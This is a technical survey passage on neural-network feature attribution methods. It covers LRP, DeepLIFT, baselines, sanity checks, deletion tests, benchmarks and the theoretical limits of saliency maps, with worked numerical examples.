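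Practitioners therefore use modified rules. The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator, because a sum near zero would otherwise produce huge shares. The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. The α1β0 rule ignores negative contributions. Under this rule, the ReLU's relevance of 1 goes entirely to $x_1$, and the shares become 1 and 0.5. The total is still 1.5, but $x_2$ now counts in favour of the output instead of against it.

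*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) explains that choosing a rule also means choosing a baseline. The basic rule compares each unit with a state in which all its inputs have shrunk to zero. The α1β0 rule shrinks only the inputs that contribute positively. The opposing inputs stay as they are, so they get no share. This may suit a map of the evidence for one class, but for a temperature forecast it hides everything that lowered the forecast.

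DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in the paper with the two-input saturation example, also passes shares backwards but uses an explicit baseline. It runs the network on the baseline and on the input, and records how much each unit changes between the two. Its main rule, Rescale, replaces each unit's gradient in the backward pass with the unit's change in output divided by its change in input.

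In $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, moving $x$ from 0 to 2 changes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio of the output change to the input change is 0.5, whereas the gradient at $x = 2$ was 0. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so multiplying this ratio by the feature's change of 2 gives an attribution of 1. DeepLIFT thus needs only one backward pass to get the same answer as integrated gradients.

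The two methods do not agree on every network. Sarpong and Commey point out that results relating them assume networks of weighted sums and simple functions such as ReLU, and do not hold for networks with attention layers. The methods also differ in principle, because integrated gradients depends only on the function the network computes, while layer-by-layer rules can give different maps for two networks with identical outputs.

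### Occlusion and random masks

Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time, for example with grey, and records how far the score falls. It needs no access to the inside of the network. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the map takes 197 forward passes, including one for the intact image. In genomics, the equivalent method changes the letters of a DNA sequence one at a time.

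Occlusion is easy to interpret because each drop in score is the real effect of a specific change to the input. But the drops do not divide the output among the inputs. In the two-feature function, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1 and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it by 0.5, so the effects add up to 0.5 rather than 1.5. And when two patches contain the same information, covering either one alone may not change the score.

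RISE covers many parts at once, at random. It runs the network on a large number of masked copies and scores each feature by the average output over the copies that left it visible:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(\mathbf{x}^{(n)})\,z_i^{(n)}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{(n)}$ is the $n$th masked copy, $z_i^{(n)}$ is 1 if feature $i$ was visible in it and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the probability of being visible. For the two-feature function with $p = 0.5$, the scores are 1.75 and 1, but the average output is 1 whether $x_2$ is visible or hidden. RISE scores are useful for ranking features within one map, but a positive score does not show that a feature raised the output.

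All the methods in this table explain the same output of 1.5 at (1, 1), with zero as the baseline or replacement value.

| Method | Values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Sum | Cost for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 2 and −0.5 | 1.5 | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| Shapley values, exact | 1.5 and 0 | 1.5 | $2^d$ forward passes for $d$ features |
| LRP, basic rule | 2 and −0.5 | 1.5 | One forward and one backward pass |
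| LRP, α1β0 rule | 1 and 0.5 | 1.5 | One forward and one backward pass |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 2 and −0.5 | 1.5 | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| Occlusion | 1 and −0.5 | 0.5 | One forward pass per patch, plus one |
| RISE | 1.75 and 1 | 2.75 | One forward pass per mask |

They rank $x_1$ as more important but differ on whether $x_2$ helped, hurt or had no effect. Explanations of real networks show similar disagreement. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

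### Choosing the baseline

Changing the baseline can matter more than changing the method. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives 0.5 to each feature if the baseline is (0, 0). If the baseline is (1, 0), only $x_2$ differs from it, so $x_2$ gets the full 1. According to Sarpong and Commey, changing the baseline from zero to the data average can reverse the sign of most features' integrated gradients attributions.

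For photographs, a common default baseline is a black image, which gives black pixels no attribution, as input times gradient does. A blurred copy of the photograph avoids this. It keeps the overall colours but removes the detail, so the attributions measure what the detail added. The average of the training images can also be used, but for a large collection of photographs it is a uniform grey picture that resembles none of them. Expected gradients uses many training images as baselines and averages the results, which multiplies the computation by the number of baselines.

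Scientific data often offer baselines with a definite meaning. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, demonstrated this with 80 climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100. They trained a small network to estimate a year's global temperature, averaged over all the simulations, from one simulation's map of average temperatures for that year, which had 10,512 grid points. To do this well, the network must pick out the warming that all simulations share and ignore each one's natural fluctuations. Its average error was 0.068 °C on ten simulations kept for testing.

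For one simulation's map of 2022, the network's output was 15.4 °C. The researchers divided it among the grid points using four baselines:

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Difference to divide | Where the attributions are largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | Almost 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
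| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

The second row shows which regions made 2022 warmer than the late nineteenth century. The Himalayas account for a large part of the difference, but they are not prominent in the first row, which shows why the planet is not at 0 °C. Surprisingly, the high latitudes warmed a great deal but got almost no attribution in the second row. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that temperatures there fluctuate too much for the network to use them as a sign of global warming. Similarly, the network gave no weight to the strong El Niño pattern (a natural fluctuation in the tropical Pacific) in the 2025 map.

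The researchers take the first row as evidence that the network has learned about the heat stored in the tropics. A possible simpler explanation is that the tropics stand out largely because they are far from the baseline of 0 °C. The researchers describe the task as nearly linear, and in a linear model each attribution is a weight times the input's distance from the baseline. No simulation contained a map with 0 °C everywhere, so the network's behaviour at that baseline is also an extrapolation.

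Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps for each baseline, which Mamalakis and colleagues attribute to the simple network and task. If they had used a different baseline for each method, the maps would have differed, and a reader could easily have attributed the difference to the methods. They also argue that baselines matter particularly for regression, where the output is a quantity, because a temperature of 15.4 °C is neither high nor low until the user supplies something to compare it with. A classifier's output already implies a comparison with the other classes, so one baseline without information should suffice.

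Like input times gradient, LRP usually has a built-in baseline of zero, and what zero means depends on how the researcher prepared the data. For temperatures in Celsius, zero is the freezing point of water, but if the researcher has subtracted the average from each input, zero is the average state.

Higgs and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by training a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos. From the equations alone, they computed three references for the true system: a gradient, an input-times-gradient attribution and a path attribution. The network's maps fell into the same three groups: the plain gradient; input times gradient and LRP; and integrated gradients and Shapley values. Excluding the α1β0 rule, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference of the same type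 and at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference of another type. An LRP map and a SHAP map can therefore correlate weakly even when both are correct by their own definitions.

Even with a sensible baseline, the path from the baseline to the input can pass through unrealistic inputs. The midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure, and the midpoint between two weather maps may be physically impossible. Integrated gradients uses the network's gradients at such points, and Shapley methods similarly combine features from different inputs. Higgs and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet measured how much this distorts attributions in realistic models of the Earth.

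### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is an entry in a fixed list and cannot change slightly, so the output has no gradient with respect to it. The network first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and the output does have a gradient with respect to those numbers. To get one value per token, a program has to combine the values for all the numbers in its embedding. Adding the values from integrated gradients preserves completeness, but most points on the path between two embeddings don't correspond to any token.

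Text also has no obvious counterpart to a black image. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a baseline into the training of their model, Steerling-8B. During training, a mask symbol replaces a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and the model learns to restore them. The mask symbol therefore means "no information here", and the model has seen texts with missing tokens before. This solves the problem of unrealistic inputs only for models trained this way, and most language models instead learn to predict the next token from unmasked text.

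Attention weights, which can be read directly as a map, were a poor guide in Konda's elliptic-curve network. They can mislead partly because a position's influence also depends on the information it passes on. If that information has no bearing on the score, the position contributes nothing, even with a weight of 0.9. Sarpong and Commey also report that very different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction. Attention rollout multiplies the weights through all the layers to follow indirect routes, but it still doesn't account for the information passed along them.

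Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs new rules for attention layers. Its basic rule covers weighted sums with fixed weights, but attention weights depend on the input, so relevance has to be divided between the weights and the values they multiply. AttnLRP (2024) adapted LRP to these layers.

In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared several of these maps on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that takes images and text. They also proposed a method that needs less computation, which multiplies each attention weight by the direct effect that the information it carries has on the score. It needs no extra passes because it uses quantities the model has already computed, but it leaves out all indirect effects. For 1,000 captioned images, they deleted the pixels that each map ranked highest and measured how likely the model still found its original answer, on a scale where 100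 is the intact image and 0 is a blank one.

Deleting the top 30% of pixels left a score of 73.5 with raw attention weights, 58.5 with attention rollout, 52.9 with AttnLRP and 50.3 with the group's own method. In the opposite test, which restores pixels to a blank image, the top 30% brought the score to 16.0 with raw attention, 38.4 with rollout, 45.7 with AttnLRP and 45.2 with the group's method. Raw attention was clearly the worst in both tests. The new method's small lead in the deletion test is weaker evidence because its developers ran the comparison. Restoring only the top 5% of pixels had almost no effect with any map, so no map identified a small region that was enough for the answer.

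Agreement between methods is no substitute for such tests. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a small neural classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using 116 internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small. They then ranked the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and input times gradient. The three rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. They also changed each feature inside the language model and measured how far its preference shifted between "wonderful" and "awful". The rankings correlated with the size of these shifts at only 0.20 to 0.28, and the signs of the attributions did not reliably predict the direction of the shifts.

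The gap may arise partly from the design, because the attributions explained the small classifier while the interventions measured the language model. The weights of a second, linear classifier, which are its gradient, correlated with the direction of the shifts at 0.41, compared with −0.05 for the attributions. This is consistent with the difference between sensitivity and attribution, since raising a feature and watching the output tests sensitivity. The attributions correlated better with the size of the shifts, at 0.26 compared with 0.10 for the weights.

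Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to create cases with a known cause. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment to a neutral sentence, the attributions scored 0.79 at identifying the internal features that had changed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the score was 0.52.

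## Checking that a map reflects the model

When people judge a saliency map by eye, they measure its plausibility, or how well it matches what they think should matter. Anyone studying a model needs faithfulness, which is how well the map matches what the model uses. The two can conflict. If a classifier recognises horses by a source tag, a faithful map highlights the tag, even though a map outlining the horse would look more plausible.

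### What agreement with experts can test

In medicine, researchers can measure plausibility because doctors can outline the visible signs of disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared maps with such outlines and found that the maps located disease less accurately than radiologists did. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) made a similar comparison for 520 findings in X-rays from Stanford Hospital, counting a hit when the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline. The hit rate was 57.5% for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who marked a single point.

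This comparison shows whether a map can point to the disease, but not whether the map is faithful to the model. A miss has at least two possible explanations: the map may misrepresent the model, or the model may rely on something outside the outline. A hit is ambiguous too. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the convolutional network's maps hit an enlarged heart 96% of the time, but the heart is large and near the middle of the picture, so a poor map could easily hit it by accident.

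Hospitals might still use maps as a warning that a prediction may be wrong if the bright areas lie outside the chest. Chapagai and colleagues tested this idea on 303,768 decisions per network, from hospitals in the United States and Vietnam. They divided the share of the attribution inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. For example, if the chest fills half the image and holds 80% of the attribution, the result is 1.6, which is typical of their convolutional network.

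They then measured how well this number separated correct findings from false alarms, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the convolutional network at the training hospital, the number scored 0.484 and the network's own confidence scored 0.646. In Vietnam, the number scored 0.618 and confidence 0.685. Adding the map to an error detector fitted at the training hospital never raised the detector's score by more than 0.011. In Vietnam, it lowered the detector's score for the convolutional network by 0.023 because the relation between the map and correctness had reversed.

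The measure is crude because it records only whether the attribution lies within the chest, not whether it lies on the diseased spot. Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who displays heatmaps as a safeguard. Both networks' maps passed the weight randomization test described next, so a map can depend on what the model learned and still be useless for spotting the model's mistakes.

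### Randomizing the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, started from a minimal requirement. If a map explains what a network learned, then destroying what the network learned should change the map. Their weight test has four steps:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again.
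3. Continue down through the network, one layer or block at a time, until all the weights are random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

They also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact. They measured similarity with the rank correlation between the two maps, with and without signs, and with two measures from image processing. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps, and the other measure compares the directions of their edges.

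Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Integrated gradients and input times gradient gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had randomized many layers. The correlation between absolute values also stayed high, but the correlation between signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

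The split arises from multiplying by the input. Take four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and two random gradients, (0.5, −0.8, 0.3, −0.6) and (−0.2, 0.4, −0.7, 0.5). The products are (0, 0, 0.3, −0.6) and (0, 0, −0.7, 0.5). If the signs are dropped, both maps are dark on the left and bright on the right, even though the gradients are unrelated. The maps disagree at both bright pixels only when the signs are kept. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed that this multiplication carries the input's structure into the map. They also found that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text, so a method tested on photographs still needs to be tested on the data at hand.

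The label test checks whether a map depends on the relation between inputs and labels. Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. Such a network has memorized the labels and does no better than guessing on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten digit, and maps from integrated gradients still showed the digit's shape. An analyst could easily mistake such a map for a sensible explanation, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

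Adebayo and colleagues showed that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. They explained the resemblance for a network with one convolutional layer. In a uniform area, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes and the gradient changes with it, so even a network with random weights highlights edges.

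### When a method fails or passes for the wrong reason

A map may stay the same after randomization because the task allows little change. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so even a random network responds to it. The trained network also responds to the digit, because the digit determines the label, so the two maps agree and may both be correct.

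To remove this overlap, they built tasks in which a trained network has to rely on something a random one would not single out. For one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. For another, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and on the joined photographs it highlighted the relevant one. This evidence, mainly example maps, refutes the claim that the method never depends on the weights, but it doesn't show that the method depends on them enough. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that the method's maps barely differ between classes.

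Noise can also produce a pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, trace this to the formula for SSIM, which includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A program that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore pass. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their good score.

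The order of randomization also matters. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no weights above them can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map leaves the lake dark before and after those weights are randomized. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Suppose one group of units has values ten times as large as those of an equally large group, and its total contribution to a unit in the next layer is positive. By a theorem of Binder and colleagues, random weights give the weaker group a larger contribution only about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, its class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map would not have changed completely.

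Binder and colleagues also compared weight randomization with a blur test. In 1,000 photographs, they replaced the 30 regions that each map ranked highest with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly scored better than the plain gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients, which reverses the order from weight randomization. The blur test may overrate guided backpropagation, because blurring destroys edges and guided backpropagation highlights them. Running an edge detector through the same test would show how much of its score comes from edges alone. Binder and colleagues recommend using weight randomization only as a pass-or-fail test, not for ranking the methods that pass.

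Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their smooth version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which removes much of the speckle. It randomizes from the bottom up, so that features from the trained lower layers don't survive. Their efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It sorts a map's values into bins and computes the entropy $\xi$, a number that is high when the values spread evenly over the bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy when all the weights become random:

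$$q = \frac{\xi(\text{map after}) - \xi(\text{map before})}{\xi(\text{map before})}$$

If the entropy goes from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. A random network should give a less orderly map, so a higher score is better.

Under the smooth version, the scores of gradient-based methods worsened most, as the argument about noise predicts, but most of the gap between methods remained. The largest difference in SSIM shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 in another. Under the efficient version, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods. But in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a map of random numbers, which is hard to accept as a measure of their faithfulness. Hedström and colleagues rated the reliability of all three versions from their responses to small and large disturbances. The average ratings ranged from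 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect, and the repaired versions usually rated slightly higher than the original.

All the methods tested changed at least somewhat when the weights did, so all of them passed if the test is treated as pass-or-fail. Passing rules out very little, but failure on a suitable task is still a good reason to stop using a method to study what a model learned.

### Deleting and restoring features

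Deletion tests leave the model alone and change the input. A program removes the features that the map ranks highest, then the next highest, and records the model's confidence in its answer after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. The area under the curve condenses this into one number, and lower is better. The following made-up confidences show the calculation:

| Share of pixels deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
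|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.300 |
| Random order | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.475 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.550 |

For map A, the average heights of the four segments are 0.65, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Each segment is 0.25 wide, so the area is 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30. Map B does worse than deleting pixels at random. This can't be seen from its area alone, so the test must include a random order for comparison.

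The insertion test instead starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked features first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Insertion and deletion can disagree when features duplicate one another. In the saturating function with two inputs, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 1), deleting either input changes nothing, while adding either one to an empty input restores the full output. If the deletion curve falls slowly at first, the map may be wrong or the model may be using duplicate evidence, and the insertion curve helps distinguish these cases.

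Both tests run the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data. When a hundred grey squares cover parts of a photograph, the model's confidence may fall because the squares are unfamiliar, not because the pixels they hide mattered. Sarpong and Commey report a finding by Sara Hooker and colleagues that this effect alone can make a map appear faithful. Weight randomization has a related problem because it makes the model unrealistic, although the input stays realistic.

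### How the replacement changes the verdict

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They trained a transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, then ran the deletion test on 116 scans with four ways of removing a patch. Three painted over the patch, using black, white or the lowest value in the scan. The black and white values were ten standard deviations from the average, outside the range of any test scan. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the patch out of the transformer's attention calculations, so it needs no replacement value.

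The table gives the deletion areas for a random order and three methods. Gradient attention rollout is attention rollout weighted by the gradient of a class. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies each value in a feature map by its own gradient instead of by an average gradient.

| Replacement | Random order | Gradient attention rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
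| Lowest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method is clearly better than chance, probably because the first few patches already disrupt the network so badly that their position hardly matters. Someone who had run only this test could have concluded that all the maps were worthless, but all three methods beat the random order by a wide margin with attention masking.

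Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends on the replacement. This is less well supported for the top two methods, because their confidence intervals overlap in every row. The evidence that the gap to random order changes is much stronger.

They found a larger reversal when they averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. This put the methods on equal terms with attention weights, which give one map for all classes. Grad-CAM normally gives a separate map for each class, which is an advantage in a test that tracks confidence in one class. With averaging, its deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which moved it from well ahead of the transformer's last-layer attention, at 0.407, to well behind it.

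The network was right on only 57% of the test scans. This does not invalidate the comparison, since a map can be faithful to a poor model, but the rankings may differ for a better one. Attention masking works only for transformers, so choosing what replaces a deleted pixel remains a problem for convolutional networks.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2018 to test saliency maps without giving classifiers unfamiliar inputs. As *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes it, the tester deletes the top-ranked share of pixels from the training images and trains new classifiers on what is left. If the map found the important pixels, accuracy should drop sharply as more pixels are deleted. Because the new classifiers were trained on images with deleted pixels, the drop should not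 come from the unfamiliarity of such images. Several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking on this test.

But the new classifier is a different model, so the result is ambiguous. Suppose a map correctly shows that a classifier recognises some horses by the source tag. ROAR deletes the tags, the new classifier learns to recognise the animals, and accuracy hardly falls. The tester would conclude that the tag was unimportant. It is unimportant for the task, but the original model relied on it. The filled area can also reveal the class. If a map traces the strokes of a handwritten 7 and ROAR fills them with grey, the new classifier can read the 7 from the shape of the grey area, and accuracy stays high even though the map was right.

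A large drop in accuracy under ROAR is good evidence that the deleted pixels held information about the label that the rest of the image could not replace. This is more direct evidence about the data than about the model. A small drop is not enough on its own to support a claim about either. ROAR also requires a full training run for each method and each share of deleted pixels, and more if the tester repeats runs to account for chance differences.

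ROAD, a later test by Rong and colleagues (2022), keeps the original model and tries to make the altered images more realistic by filling deleted areas with values that resemble ordinary image content instead of one fixed colour. This avoids the most obvious artefacts, but the result then depends partly on how the areas are filled. If the fill is too accurate, it restores the evidence that the tester meant to delete.

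### Data with known answers

Nobody knows the correct map for a real network, so none of these tests can compare a map with it. Researchers can get closer to that comparison by designing the data themselves. In the joined photographs of Yona and Greenfeld, the baboon carries no information about the label, so an accurate network has to rely on the espresso. A tester can also plant a shortcut, such as a word that appears in every positive review, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the map highlights it. Sarpong and Commey consider this especially useful for text, where many real shortcuts are single words or stock phrases that are easy to insert.

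Planted features show where a map should be bright, but checking how bright it should be requires a target computed from a known formula. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022) built a benchmark of this kind in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*. They generated artificial climate maps and computed the target for each map by applying a separate function to the value at each grid point and adding the results. Each point's share of the target is therefore its own term in the sum, with no interactions between points to divide up. They then trained a network to reproduce the target and compared its attribution maps with the known shares.

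A two-feature version shows how to read such a benchmark. Take

$$y = |x_1| + 2x_2$$

at the input (−3, 1). Relative to a baseline of zero, the shares are 3 and 2. Integrated gradients returns exactly these values if the network has learned the formula perfectly. The gradient is (−1, 2), which disagrees with the shares about both the size and the sign for $x_1$. It is nevertheless a correct account of sensitivity, since raising $x_1$ from −3 lowers $y$. A benchmark can only grade methods that aim at the quantity it defines, which is why Higgs and colleagues computed separate references for gradients and attributions in their study of the Lorenz-63 system.

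A mismatch between the map and the formula can also come from the network. The formula describes the data, but the network may have learned another way to predict the target, for instance by inferring the value at one grid point from its neighbours. A faithful map should then differ from the formula. High accuracy on new data makes this less likely but does not rule it out when the inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring temperatures are. Passing a benchmark shows only that the method works for similar networks and data. A method that handles an easy case, such as a sum of separate terms, may still fail on a classifier whose features interact.

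### What to report

The result of every test above depends on choices that a finished heatmap does not reveal. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things that any study using attributions should report:

| Part | Items |
|---|---|
| The question | 1. The model, its training and the output explained<br>2. What counts as a feature, and any clipping, smoothing or removal of signs for display<br>3. The baseline |
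| The method | 4. What it means for a feature to be absent<br>5. The path or the sampling scheme<br>6. Which properties, such as completeness, the method satisfies<br>7. The number of steps or samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty |
| The evidence | 8. The result of at least one randomization test<br>9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability<br>10. Known weaknesses that apply to this case |

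The report can be short. One example covers integrated gradients on a photograph classifier in a single paragraph. The output is the class score, the baseline is a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, and the path has 200 steps, with an error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps. The paragraph also includes the test results and a warning that saturated ReLUs may still distort the map.

Sarpong and Commey present the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Its ninth item requires a measure of faithfulness but not the replacement values used to calculate it. The breast MRI results show that a deletion area is nearly meaningless without those values.

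### A minimum set of checks

This order puts the cheap checks first, along with those that can rule out a method before anyone spends time on it.

1. Write down the output, the features, the baseline and whether the map keeps its signs. If the method claims completeness, add up the shares and compare the total with the difference in output.
2. Randomize all the weights and compare the signed maps before and after. If they barely differ, repeat the test on a task where a random network should not highlight the right answer. Drop the method if it fails there too. If the study is about how inputs relate to labels, also train a network on shuffled labels.
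3. Plant a feature with a known role in similar data, train the same type of network and confirm that it uses the feature. Then check that the map finds it.
4. Run deletion and insertion on the real model with at least two kinds of replacement. Include a random order and an edge detector (or, for data other than images, the size of the input values) as controls, and give confidence intervals.
5. Change the particular feature that the map singles out and see whether the output responds as the map implies, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tags.
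6. Compare the map with expert opinion last. By then there is some reason to trust the map, so a disagreement with the experts is more likely to reveal something about the model.

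## Limits on what any map can say about a model

A map can mislead even when it is computed correctly and passes every check. It reduces a function of many variables to one number per input feature, so models that behave very differently can have the same map. Maps can also differ between two models that make identical predictions.

### Same predictions, different score gradients

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use this fact to show that score gradients are not unique. Take any function $g$ of the input and add it to every class score:

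$$\tilde S_c(\mathbf{x}) = S_c(\mathbf{x}) + g(\mathbf{x})$$

Every term in the softmax then has an extra factor $e^{g(\mathbf{x})}$, which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. But every score gradient changes by the gradient of $g$. In the following example, network B is network A with $g = 5x_2 - 2x_1$ added to both scores.

| At the input (1, 1) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "cat" | $2x_1 = 2$ | $5x_2 = 5$ |
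| Score for "dog" | $x_2 = 1$ | $6x_2 - 2x_1 = 4$ |
| Probability of "cat" | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient of the "cat" score | (2, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Gradient of the "cat" probability | (0.39, −0.20) | (0.39, −0.20) |

The two networks give the same probabilities for every input, so no experiment on their predictions could tell them apart. Yet the score map for A shows only $x_1$, and the score map for B shows only $x_2$. In B, increasing $x_2$ raises the score for "cat", but it raises the score for "dog" more, so "cat" becomes less likely.

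*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, a standard photograph classifier. After an alteration that left the probabilities unchanged, heatmaps computed from the scores highlighted the upper left corner whatever the class, while those computed from the probabilities stayed the same. The alteration was deliberate, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two ordinary training runs could also produce networks with the same outputs and very different score gradients.

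Score gradients often look sensible even though they can be almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a network's scores also carry information about what images of each class typically look like. They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, by training some networks to model the images better and one to model them worse. They then deleted the pixels that each gradient map ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least with maps from the networks that modelled the images better. These maps even identified the pixels that were unimportant to an ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did. A map can therefore do well on a deletion test partly because it contains information about the images rather than about the classifier under study.

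Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using score gradients for interpretation, but some evidence goes against this advice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests maps on networks trained to respond to planted patterns, called backdoors. Gradient methods and path methods such as integrated gradients located the patterns better when they explained scores, while Grad-CAM-type methods did better with probabilities. The ambiguity means that score gradients can mislead, but we can't tell from it how often they do. An easy precaution is to compute the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which is (2, −1) for both networks in the table.

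Gradients of the loss avoid this ambiguity, but they can change greatly when the loss barely changes. Adding a ripple $\epsilon \sin(m x_i)$ to the loss changes it by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its gradient by as much as $m\epsilon$, which is 10 when $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$.

### What a complete attribution leaves open

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. For example, a 2021 study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and others took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

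The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The method is complete, so its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.
- The method is linear, in a narrower sense than the one used earlier. If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

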